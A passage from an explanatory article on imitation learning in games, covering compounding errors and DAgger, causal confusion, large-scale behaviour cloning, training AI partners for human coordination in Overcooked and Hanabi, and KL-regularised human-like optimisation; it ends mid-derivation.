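Lower randomness also reduces variety. Drivatars were meant to differ from one another, with one opponent braking early and another late. If every car took the most popular action, they would drive in single file, much like the computer opponents that Drivatars replaced.

A designer can also leave the imitation model unchanged and block particular actions, as Forza's developers did with deliberate contact by strangers' Drivatars. This is quick, but it reintroduces hand-written rules. Even retraining Maia-2's output layers required the best move for every training position. Chess engines can easily provide those moves, but no engine can provide the best way to share a corner in a racing game.

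### When mistakes are wanted

A designer may want to keep the mistakes. A chess player rated 1000 may well want an opponent with the same rating, whose mistakes a person at that level might notice and punish. Lowering the randomness is wrong for that player, because it made a model that imitates players rated up to 1000 play at about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would score only about 5% against it.

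Racing players also want their opponents to make some errors, though perhaps not ones that end the player's own race. When Esaki announced that the new Drivatars no longer copied anyone, he also promised that they would make natural mistakes, such as braking too late and running wide. One previewer, in PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff, the AI is what makes Forza Motorsport*, loved the opponents' recklessness and begged the studio not to tone them down. A few months later, the studio made toning them down its priority.

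In teaching, whether a program should copy human mistakes depends on what it is for. A chess coach choosing exercises for a player rated 1100 might want to know which wrong move that player is likely to try, and Maia-2 at a low setting gives a reasonable guess. But the coach shouldn't treat the program as a model of the player's mind, because when both leave a bishop to be taken, the player may have missed the attack, whereas the program's internal numbers include it. As Jiao and colleagues point out, a simulated student that is meant to show what a real one knows has to match the student's knowledge as well as the errors. A tutor doesn't need to lose any knowledge to pitch an explanation at a beginner's level.

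## Why do imitators go wrong in unfamiliar situations?

Suppose the people who recorded laps for the copying driver all kept near the middle of the track. On one bend, the copying driver steers slightly too little and ends up a metre too far out, closer to the wall than any of them went. It has no examples of what to do from there, so its next action is partly a guess. A bad guess takes it closer still, and a few moments later it is scraping along the wall.

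In a game, each action helps determine the next situation, so an imitator's own errors cause distribution shift by leading it into situations unlike those it was trained on. A program that labels photographs doesn't cause this problem for itself, because its errors don't affect which photograph comes next.

### How quickly errors add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how bad this can get. Suppose a game lasts T steps and the player can lose at most 1 point per step. The clone's error rate, ε, is how often it picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert visits.

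1. Until its first error, the clone is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that the first error comes at any given step is about ε at most.
2. There are T steps at which it could happen, so the chance that it happens at all is at most εT.
3. In the worst case the clone never recovers and loses a point on every remaining step, which is at most T points.

If an imitator makes errors at a rate of ε per step over T steps, and each error can lose it up to T points, it will score at most εT² points below the expert on average. If each error instead loses about one point and the agent then carries on as the expert would, the gap is only about εT. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the gap is at most 100 points in the first case and about 1 point in the second.

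The figure of 100 is pessimistic, since it would mean losing every step of every game. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the average loss, counting every step after the first error, is about 37 points. The more serious problem is that the loss grows faster than the length of the game, T. At an error rate of 0.1%, a clone that never recovers loses about 5 points in a game of 100 steps and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a game of 200.

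The agent gets the slower growth only if the game allows recovery from mistakes and the agent has the skill to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the extra loss as uεT, where u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert needs five steps to recover, u is about 5. But ε here must be the error rate in the situations that the agent itself reaches, and recordings of good players give it little practice in those.

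### Asking the player what to do there

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Record the expert playing and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy play, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

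After several rounds, the researchers keep the policy that does best in testing. In early rounds, they can let the expert make some of the moves so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

One test of this used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space, so a kart that runs wide falls off. A person demonstrated the steering. The plain clone fell off just as often after 20 laps of demonstrations as after a few, because the laps were all much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

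In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could look up the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the clone had no examples of standing right up against one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations didn't help. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's answers for those situations then taught them to jump free. The final policies covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long. Cloned players of the cooking game Overcooked also get stuck.

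A planning program can answer thousands of such questions, but a person finds it awkward to steer a car that doesn't respond. A common compromise is to let the person take over. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) had people watch their agent play 3D games, take the controls when it got stuck, and hand them back once it was out of trouble. The agent then trained only on the parts the people played, which made up less than 1% of the data. The level-design tool from Electronic Arts works in a similar way.

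### Do longer games need far more recordings?

For over a decade researchers took the εT² result to mean that plain cloning is a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. Under certain conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, a clone falls short of its expert by at most

8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

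where n is the number of recorded games, R is the most reward that one game can give, and |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent (the simple version of the proof assumes a finite number). The length of the game doesn't appear. If the only reward is 1 for a win, a long game needs no more recordings than a short one. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. Under the older analysis it grew with T².

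The improvement comes from looking at whole games instead of single steps. Cloning maximises a sum of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole recording. A policy that errs on 1% of steps would reproduce a 100-step game 37% of the time and a 200-step game only 13% of the time, so training penalises it more heavily on longer recordings. Foster and colleagues show that with enough recordings, the chance of departing from the expert even once in a game becomes small, however long the game is.

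The older theorem is still correct. A clone that really does have an error rate of 1% per step can do as badly as Ross and Bagnell calculated. The new result concerns how many recordings it takes to get a good clone, and it needs these conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic objective, as most cloning now does, and doesn't merely count mismatched actions.
- The network is able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
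- The same network weights handle every step of the game, which is true of nearly all modern agents.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

Human players don't meet the last condition. When the expert's choices vary and every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². In the worst case, asking the expert questions doesn't reduce that number. The growth is slower if no single action can change the final result by much.

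People often fail the second condition too, because they act on information the network doesn't receive, such as a sound or a friend's remark. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which cloning performs worse than the expert for a similar reason.

Foster and colleagues designed their experiments to meet these conditions. Their experts for a walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert. As predicted, longer episodes didn't make these clones noticeably worse. Clones did get worse as sequences got longer on a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complicated expert.

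The kart experiment is consistent with this, because the kart's controller was a weighted sum of pixel colours, which almost certainly couldn't represent the person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues also expect that questioning the expert will often help in practice. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's opening action is very complicated to predict, but the correction after a wrong opening action is simple. A plain clone needs many recordings to learn the opening action, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

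### Braking because the brake light is on

A clone can also go wrong by relying on the wrong clue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, a lit brake light strongly predicts that the driver will be braking in the next frame, so the network can predict braking very well while ignoring pedestrians. On the road, the light comes on only after the network itself brakes, so a network that relies on the light won't start braking when a pedestrian appears.

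Imitators can mistake something that merely accompanies a player's action for its cause. This error, called causal confusion, happens easily in games because people hold keys down. If a player changes keys once a second and the game records 20 frames a second, "do the same as in the last frame" is right 95% of the time. A policy that has learned only this rule looks accurate on recordings, but if it takes over a character that is standing still, the character never moves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

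An unusual symptom is that giving the agent more information makes it play worse. de Haan and colleagues added a small number to the screens of three Atari games to show the previous action. In Pong, the clone that received the number predicted the expert's actions better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored less when it played. They also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, where one clone received the car's recent path and the other didn't:

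| Clone | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Someone choosing between these two by their accuracy on recordings would pick the worse driver. Move-matching accuracy and similar measures have the same problem whenever one of the models being compared has extra information about the player's past actions. This also complicates the case for giving agents a longer memory, although a longer memory did help a Minecraft agent stay near the waterfall it had built.

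To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, so that it could drive with the brake light hidden, for example. To test which subset worked, they either let versions of the policy play and compared their scores, or asked the expert about the situations where the versions disagreed most. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking, on the reasonable assumption that players look at what they are reacting to.

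### Does more data fix it?

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) varied the network size and the amount of data over a wide range. The imitators eventually matched the expert in seven of eight Atari games. NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, was much harder. The expert for NetHack was AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules, and the researchers collected about 55 billion steps of its play.

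The best clone scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier clone and 17,274 for AutoAscend. The fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's score, so continuing the same approach would probably not have closed the gap. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that missing information partly explains it. AutoAscend tracks much of what happened earlier in the game and uses the character's inventory, which previous clones often didn't receive. Predictions improved when the network could look back as far as about 4,000 steps, and when it received the inventory.

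In these experiments, networks that made better predictions also scored higher, unlike in the Grand Theft Auto driving results. The two findings are compatible because Tuyls and colleagues compared networks of different sizes with the same inputs, whereas the two driving clones had different inputs.

Yue and colleagues studied causal confusion directly, first in a toy version of the brake-light problem, where deeper networks learned faster to brake for the obstacle instead of the light. They then trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on human play. To test each model, they replaced about half the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a model only repeated its last action, its predictions would hardly change. The predictions changed more for larger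 models and for models trained on more data, except when there were only about 400 hours of data.

This is good evidence that scale makes a model rely less on its own past actions, but weaker evidence that the model reasons about causes, because the measure doesn't show which part of the picture affects the model's actions. A driving model that braked in response to its own brake light would easily pass, since the light is in the picture.

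The researchers could have avoided the copycat problem by not giving the model its past actions. They included those actions because the model then held keys down for several frames before switching, as people do, and its play looked more human.

Larger models played modestly better. The largest finished a hovercraft lap in 36.8 seconds on average, against 41.1 for the smallest, but the difference in a simple shooting game was well within the variation between runs. People who watched videos of the models playing commercial games preferred the larger ones. In a Quake maze, the models often failed to press all three buttons that open a door. Skipping a button hardly affects how well a model predicts recorded play, and neither does missing the moment when a Minecraft player finishes a house. Giving the model the written instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate considerably.

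Yue and colleagues also found a distribution shift that wasn't caused by the agent's errors. The training videos had been compressed, unlike the live game, and the two programs that shrank the images used slightly different methods. People couldn't see the difference between the methods, but it contributed to the agent playing poorly in the game despite good results in training. Using the same code to shrink both sets of images and randomly altering the colours and sharpness of the training images largely fixed the problem.

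### Forty thousand hours of play

The largest imitation projects now use tens of thousands of hours of recorded play. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA agent that learned from public videos in which players show their controller on the screen. A separate program read the button presses from the video. By contrast, *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes Script2Play, an imitator that needed only about 150 hours of play, none of it human. However, the researchers built it on a model already trained on images and text.

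| Agent | Hours of play | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000, from over 1,000 games | Public videos |
| Game-TARS | About 20,000, plus 2,000 for later training | Partly paid players |
| Pixels2Play (Yue and colleagues) | Over 8,300 | Experienced players |
| Script2Play | 150 | Synthetic demonstrations |

Hours of data are only a rough guide, because the projects filter and count them differently. NitroGen started with 71,000 hours and removed stretches where the player was mostly idle, because an agent trained with them included was idle too often.

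NitroGen handles unfamiliar levels fairly well. In games it had trained on, it did about as well on randomly generated levels as on fixed ones it might have memorised.

Magne and colleagues left one game out of NitroGen's training data, then trained the agent further on that game and compared it with a network trained only on that game. The earlier training on other games raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action game. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement would raise a 40% success rate to 50%. With 30 hours of data from the 3D game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. The experiment doesn't show how well NitroGen would play a new game without further training.

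The agent also reacts only to the current frame and can't plan far ahead or follow instructions. Training on 40,000 hours of video taught it skills that many games share, but not the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### Agents trained by reward have practised recovering

Agents trained by reward also fail outside their training. Sony's racing agent slowed down when it followed other cars at a distance it had rarely met in training, and KataGo lost games involving a ring of stones that amateurs can handle. But reinforcement learning has an advantage when the agent's own mistakes cause the trouble. If the points driver runs wide during training, it has to continue from there, and it earns more points if it gets back on course. By the end of training, it has recovered this way many times.

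An agent trained on a reward has much less practice with other people's habits than with its own mistakes. Sony's agents, for example, were caught out by drivers who braked early. A cloned driver would have seen plenty of early braking in its training examples, but few of its own mistakes.

Practice can help a clone. The highest-scoring learned agent in Tuyls and colleagues' list of NetHack agents began as a clone, then improved by playing for reward, and scored 10,588. A different team built it, so the gap between its score and that of Tuyls and colleagues' clone isn't a clean measure of what practice adds. Practice also requires a reward and a version of the game that the agent can play repeatedly, and few commercial games offer either.

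DAgger lets the imitator practise without a reward, but it takes up a person's time. DAgger and reward training can also teach different ways of recovering. After running wide, a driver trained on points learns whatever regains the most points, which might be bouncing off the wall, while one trained with DAgger learns what the person would have done there.

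## Which agents do people play well with, and which do they like?

A human player's mistakes can help or hurt an AI agent, depending on the kind of game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show this with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In each, the AI goes left or right, then the person goes left or right, and the game ends.

The first game is competitive, so whatever is good for the AI is bad for the person. If the AI goes left, the person's best reply leaves it with very little, so it goes right, where it is sure of at least 3 points. The person then picks the wrong reply, and the AI gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same score. The AI goes left because both can get 8 points there if the person chooses correctly. The person chooses wrongly again, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

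A program that plans for the strongest possible opponent is also safe against a weak one, at least if its plan is correct. KataGo's play only approximates such a plan, which is how a poor player could beat it. Planning for the best possible partner gives no guarantee of playing well with a weaker one, even if the plan is correct.

An agent can do better if it knows how often people slip. Suppose going right in the cooperative game earned 5 points (an invented number) whatever the person did. If the person slips with probability p, going left earns 8(1 − p) + p, or 8 − 7p, points on average. Left is then the better choice only if p is below 3/7, about 43%. The agent can't work out p from the rules of the game, but it might be able to estimate it from recordings of people playing.

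A partner can also upset the plan without making a mistake, by following a different convention, such as going left through a door instead of right. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself has settled on one convention and never had to deal with a partner who uses another. Self-play keeps pushing an agent to try new things in a competitive game, because its opponent exploits any weakness it finds, but once two copies find a convention that works in a cooperative game, nothing pushes them to try another.

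### A kitchen for two

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks keep bumping into each other, a ring that they have to walk round in the same direction, and one where a counter separates them, so neither can make a soup alone.

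The team recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen after discarding the very poor ones. They trained one clone on half of the recordings and a second on the other half. The first clone was available during training, and the second, the proxy, stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests. Each clone received 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion, rather than the raw screen. A hand-written rule made a clone take a random action if it was stuck in one place for three steps.

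The researchers then compared these players:

- an agent trained by self-play
- an agent trained in a population, where the worst agents are regularly replaced by altered copies of the best
- the first clone itself
- an agent trained by reward with the first clone as its partner

The last of these uses imitation to create the partner and the reward to train the agent to play with such a partner.

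The self-play and population agents did extremely well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even the plain clone when paired with the proxy. The agent trained alongside the clone did best overall, and the clone tended to fall in between. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker cook than the partners the agents were used to. But an agent trained with the proxy itself scored far more than the self-play agents did, so most of the points were attainable.

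The researchers also had 60 people each play with one type of agent. The agent trained alongside the clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant, but smaller than in the simulation. The plain clone wasn't tested with people, so the finding that imitation falls in the middle comes only from games with the proxy. In some kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained alongside the clone than pairs of people did together. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent would also have beaten the clone, since a clone rarely does better than the people it copies.

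They suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In the ring kitchen, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with their partner until the partner gave way. A person soon learns to give way, but the proxy can't learn during a game, so the self-play agents look better with people. The agent trained alongside the clone was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

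An inaccurate clone can do harm, however. Carroll and colleagues tried a program that planned its moves using a model of its partner. It did well when the model was exactly right, but got stuck in loops when it planned for the first clone and played with the proxy. The learned agent coped better with the same inaccuracy, though it gained less from its training in the two kitchens where the clones played poorly. A clone's errors also compound, and an agent trained with it may learn to rely on behaviour that no person would show.

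### Practising with strangers

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result, though they thought it unlikely. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have benefited from encountering a wider range of situations, regardless of whether the clone resembled a person. If so, a designer could get the same benefit from any sufficiently varied set of partners, without recording human players.

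Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried that in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents start from different random settings, so they may develop different conventions. The program saves a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then trains for reward with partners drawn from these 96 copies. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

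The agent did much worse when the researchers removed the clumsy partners from its training and kept only the fully trained ones. Its team's deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an AI trained to imitate human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that had never been trained.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games and said after every two games which partner they preferred. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest and was the most preferred, ahead of self-play, ordinary population training, and an agent trained alongside a human clone, as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. It also happened to play more like people, using both pots about equally in kitchens that had two, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

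This is good evidence that a designer can do without recordings of people in this game, but weaker evidence that human data is worse. The rival agent had practised with a single clone of human players, made from half of five recorded games per kitchen, while the winner had practised with 96 artificial partners. The number of partners may therefore have mattered more than whether they imitated people. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

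### The partner who prefers tomatoes

All 96 of those partners were trying to maximise the same score, but people may have other preferences. In one kitchen in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, and onion soup scores better because the tomatoes are a long walk away. Every partner that Fictitious Co-Play produced there made only onion soup. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent dropped onions into the pot with the tomatoes, and the mixture was worth nothing.

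Their remedy is to give each practice partner a hidden reward of its own:

hidden reward = w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

The events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup. The program draws the weights w at random, so one partner might gain points for every tomato it touches and another might lose points for delivering anything. The program discards partners that behave too much alike and mixes the rest with partners that pursue the normal score. The agent then trains with all of them, but its own reward is still the game's normal score.

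With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, this agent's team scored 278, while the teams of three rivals trained without hidden rewards scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, only the new agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that a person had begun filling with tomatoes. When the person preferred onions, it did about as well as the others, scoring 340 compared with their 325 to 344. The volunteers, who could first play however they liked, ranked it the most helpful.

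The researchers proved that for any fixed way of playing, there is some hidden reward that produces it. In practice, though, they had to list the events by hand, and the random partners could only have preferences about things on the list. The researchers had to think of tomatoes as something people might care about, though they didn't need to know in advance that some people prefer them. To represent a person who likes to keep the counters tidy, they would have to add another entry to the list.

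### New kitchens instead of new partners

Carroll and colleagues also suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, which they thought might force even self-play agents to cooperate in more general ways. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent, CEC, trains only with itself, but the program keeps generating new kitchens from more than 10¹⁷ possible layouts.

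Training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new people. An agent that always cooks in the same kitchen can learn a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing a button, that works only if its partner does the other half of the routine. An agent that faces a new kitchen in every game can't rely on such a routine, so it has to respond to where the pots are and what its partner is doing. Habits that work almost anywhere, such as getting out of a partner's way, should then help more than conventions that suit only one kitchen.

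Jha and colleagues tested this with 80 people in two of the original kitchens, which they had kept out of CEC's training. CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, even though that agent had trained in those kitchens. Agents that had trained in only one kitchen scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens.

New kitchens don't always get rid of conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a simpler game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal positions, CEC scored only about half as much as their own agent, CECP, which trains with varied partners in varied kitchens. If S is the score of an agent π with some partner, the methods differ only in what they average over:

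| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | S(π with itself), in one kitchen |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Average of S(π with a partner) over many partners, in one kitchen |
| CEC | Average of S(π with itself) over many kitchens |
| CECP | Average of S(π with a partner) over many partners and many kitchens |

CECP also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move, and agents trained without the prediction task scored clearly lower. Its internal numbers came to reflect its partner's skill, and its play changed accordingly. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion, one pot needs one more onion to start cooking, and a nearer pot needs two. With an expert partner, CECP usually uses the nearer pot, since the partner will probably add the last onion. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the farther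 pot so that at least one soup gets started.

In the study, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, including CEC and Fictitious Co-Play. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating, and less often in the way than the others.

All of this evidence comes from one small game, Overcooked. *OvercookedV2* (2025) examined why agents fail with new partners in it, concluded that the game is inadequate for comparing methods of this kind, and introduced a version designed to make coordination necessary. One simplification in the original is that both cooks can always see the whole kitchen.

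Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, removed that simplification in a similar game about making burritos. Their agent, PIP, sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells around it and often loses sight of its partner, so it estimates where the partner has gone and what the partner tends to do. In a study with 66 people, PIP scored higher than two rival agents, and people most often ranked it as the easiest to cooperate with. This suggests that practising with artificial partners can work when some information is hidden, though the cooks still have little to agree on beyond who does what.

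### Does human data still help?

The later kitchen studies mostly compare one method that uses no human recordings with another:

| Study | People | Highest score with people | Preferred or rated best | Included an agent trained on human data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Agent trained alongside a clone | Not measured | Yes |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Yes |
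| Yu and colleagues | 60 | Hidden-reward agent, or level with others | Hidden-reward agent | No |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | E3T | CEC | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | CECP | CECP on most questions reported | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | PIP | PIP | No |

CECP's success therefore shows that a good Overcooked partner can be trained without recordings of human play. Whether recordings would help remains untested, because the comparison included no agent trained on human data. It also left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people.

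Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the comparison in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* and reached the opposite conclusion from Strouse and colleagues. They report that training on human data worked very well with real people, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. Their method, GAMMA, addresses the weakness of the earlier comparison by generating many training partners from a few recordings.

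It first trains a network to summarise each recorded game as a short list of numbers, z, which describes how that person plays. A second network uses z and the game so far to predict the person's next action. The program creates a new practice partner by drawing a new z. Values between those of two recorded players should produce a partner who plays a bit like each, so the agent practises with more styles than the recordings contain. The agent then learns by reward, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did.

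GAMMA can build its practice partners from recordings of people, from games between artificial agents, or from both, and it improved results with either source. When there are few human recordings, it can draw z from the region where they lie, so that most partners are fairly human-like. Liang and colleagues argue that a plain clone captures only some of the ways people play, and that a fixed set of artificial partners may miss styles people use.

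These results fit a single ranking of training partners. Practising with one clone of a human player is better than self-play, and practising with many artificial partners is better than practising with one clone. Practising with many partners modelled on people may be better still, particularly where people do things the artificial partners never do, such as making tomato soup. In every case, the agent that people play with has learned from the game's reward, and recordings of human play help mainly by supplying partners for it to train with.

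### Points and pleasure

People sometimes prefer a partner they score lower with. In the study by Jha and colleagues, people scored highest with E3T, a self-play agent that trains with a partly random partner and learns to predict its actions. But they rated another agent, CEC, as more enjoyable, more consistent, better at adapting and less frustrating. CEC bumped into them less often than any other agent. It got out of the way even when that lowered the score, and the researchers suspect it also went along with people's poor strategies. E3T had trained in the kitchens used for the test and may have stuck more firmly to the efficient plan.

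Strouse and colleagues also found that people clearly preferred the agent trained alongside a human clone to the population agent, although they delivered about as many soups with each. Training with even one poor imitation of a person therefore made an agent more pleasant to play with, without noticeably changing the score. One participant remarked that some partners knew to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

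In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested more directly whether people like partners they can predict, and the answer was more complicated than yes. They trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable rewards and penalties for individual jobs, such as putting onions in pots and delivering dishes. During training, the program varied these values randomly and gave them to the agent as input. Afterwards, a person could set a job to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage", and the same network would behave differently.

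In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this partner. They could choose the settings of the first. They could see the settings of the second but not change them. The settings of the third were hidden. After every round, they rated the partner on a scale that the researchers divided into 21 steps. The figures below show how many steps higher the ratings were than for the partner with hidden settings, once the analysis had allowed for the number of dishes delivered and a few other differences:

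| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable, but the small gains in the other two columns could easily be due to chance. Choosing the settings also made the partner more enjoyable. Each extra dish delivered raised the enjoyment rating by 1.23 steps, slightly less than choosing the settings did.

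People didn't always choose the settings that scored best. In three of the five kitchens, they favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, since a cook with one job is easier to anticipate. People might also have wanted a job of their own. A score for delivered soup would capture neither preference. When the partner ignored its settings, people marked it down more if they had chosen those settings themselves.

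This agent learned entirely from hand-written rewards, without recordings of human play. The designers let people say how they wanted to divide the work, so they didn't have to work it out for each person. That works for preferences a player can express with two switches, but would be much harder for something like good manners in a corner.

### Hints in Hanabi

Players depend on understanding one another much more in the card game Hanabi than in Overcooked, where the cooks can usually see what needs doing. In Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own, and the team has to play cards in the right order. Players can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, because they assume that a partner had a reason for giving it at that moment.

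Agents that train together invent their own codes for hints. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. The code is efficient between the two agents, but no person would understand it immediately.

In 2021 Siu and colleagues compared a learned Hanabi partner with a rule-based one that programmers had given conventions people could follow. People preferred the rule-based partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also reports that in earlier studies, learned agents had become slightly better at the game, but people still considered rule-based agents better teammates. The best average score for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15, while pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website averaged 17. In response, the paper trains an agent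 with models of how people make decisions, because an AI rarely has access to millions of games with real people.

Later results suggest that people objected to private codes more than to learned agents as such. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two bots, without knowing which bots they were. They gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which discourages agents from reading secret meanings into each other's moves. These agents learn what a hint literally reveals before they learn to infer anything more from it. A learned partner can therefore be more popular than a rule-based one without copying people.

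The two methods are also becoming harder to separate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent, and with a learned agent. The rule-based agent's rules came from human play, and the learned agent trained by playing with it. The learned agent may therefore have picked up some human habits without training on any recordings itself. The study used these games to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, which should make later results easier to compare than when each team writes its own questions.

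### Human-like opponents

The case for making an opponent human-like depends on whether players enjoy it more, but resemblance is easier to measure than enjoyment. In Microsoft's Navigation Turing Test (2021), people watched videos of characters navigating a level of the action game Bleeding Edge and judged which ones moved like a human player. The researchers then trained programs to make the same judgement. The best programs could distinguish people from agents very accurately, but they couldn't reliably predict which of two agents the human judges would find more human-like.

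Passing such a test might not help much in a match. Researchers in Delft found that giving opponents a human-like playing style did not make them more believable to players. A player fighting an opponent sees less of its behaviour than a judge watching a video, and may care more about whether the fight is good.

Copying a particular person may be more promising. Mirror Mode (2025) tests this in a simplified version of the strategy game Fire Emblem Heroes, where the enemy learns from the player's demonstrations through a mixture of imitation and reward. The enemy copied defensive play fairly well but attacks poorly. Players recognised their own retreats and were more satisfied overall than with the standard enemy. They may have enjoyed playing against their own tactics, or just liked an enemy that sometimes retreated.

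## Can an agent optimise a reward and stay close to human play?

A designer can combine imitation with reward optimisation by training one model on recordings of human play, then training an agent to collect reward while being penalised for departing from that model. This is called human-regularised optimisation. The size of the penalty is set by a number, λ (lambda). The agent ignores how people play when λ is zero, and moves closer to the human model as λ increases, until at very large values it only imitates.

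### What the penalty does to each move

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each move in a situation, divide the agent's probability of playing it by the human model's probability, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, counting each move in proportion to how often the agent plays it. The result is zero when the agent and the model choose every move equally often, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely play. If π(a) is the agent's probability for move a and h(a) is the human model's, then

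KL = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / h(a))

Let Q(a) be the value of move a, meaning the reward the agent expects if it plays it. The agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

average value − λ × KL

At the best choice, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. That is only true if Q(a) − λ ln(π(a) / h(a)) is the same for every move it plays. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

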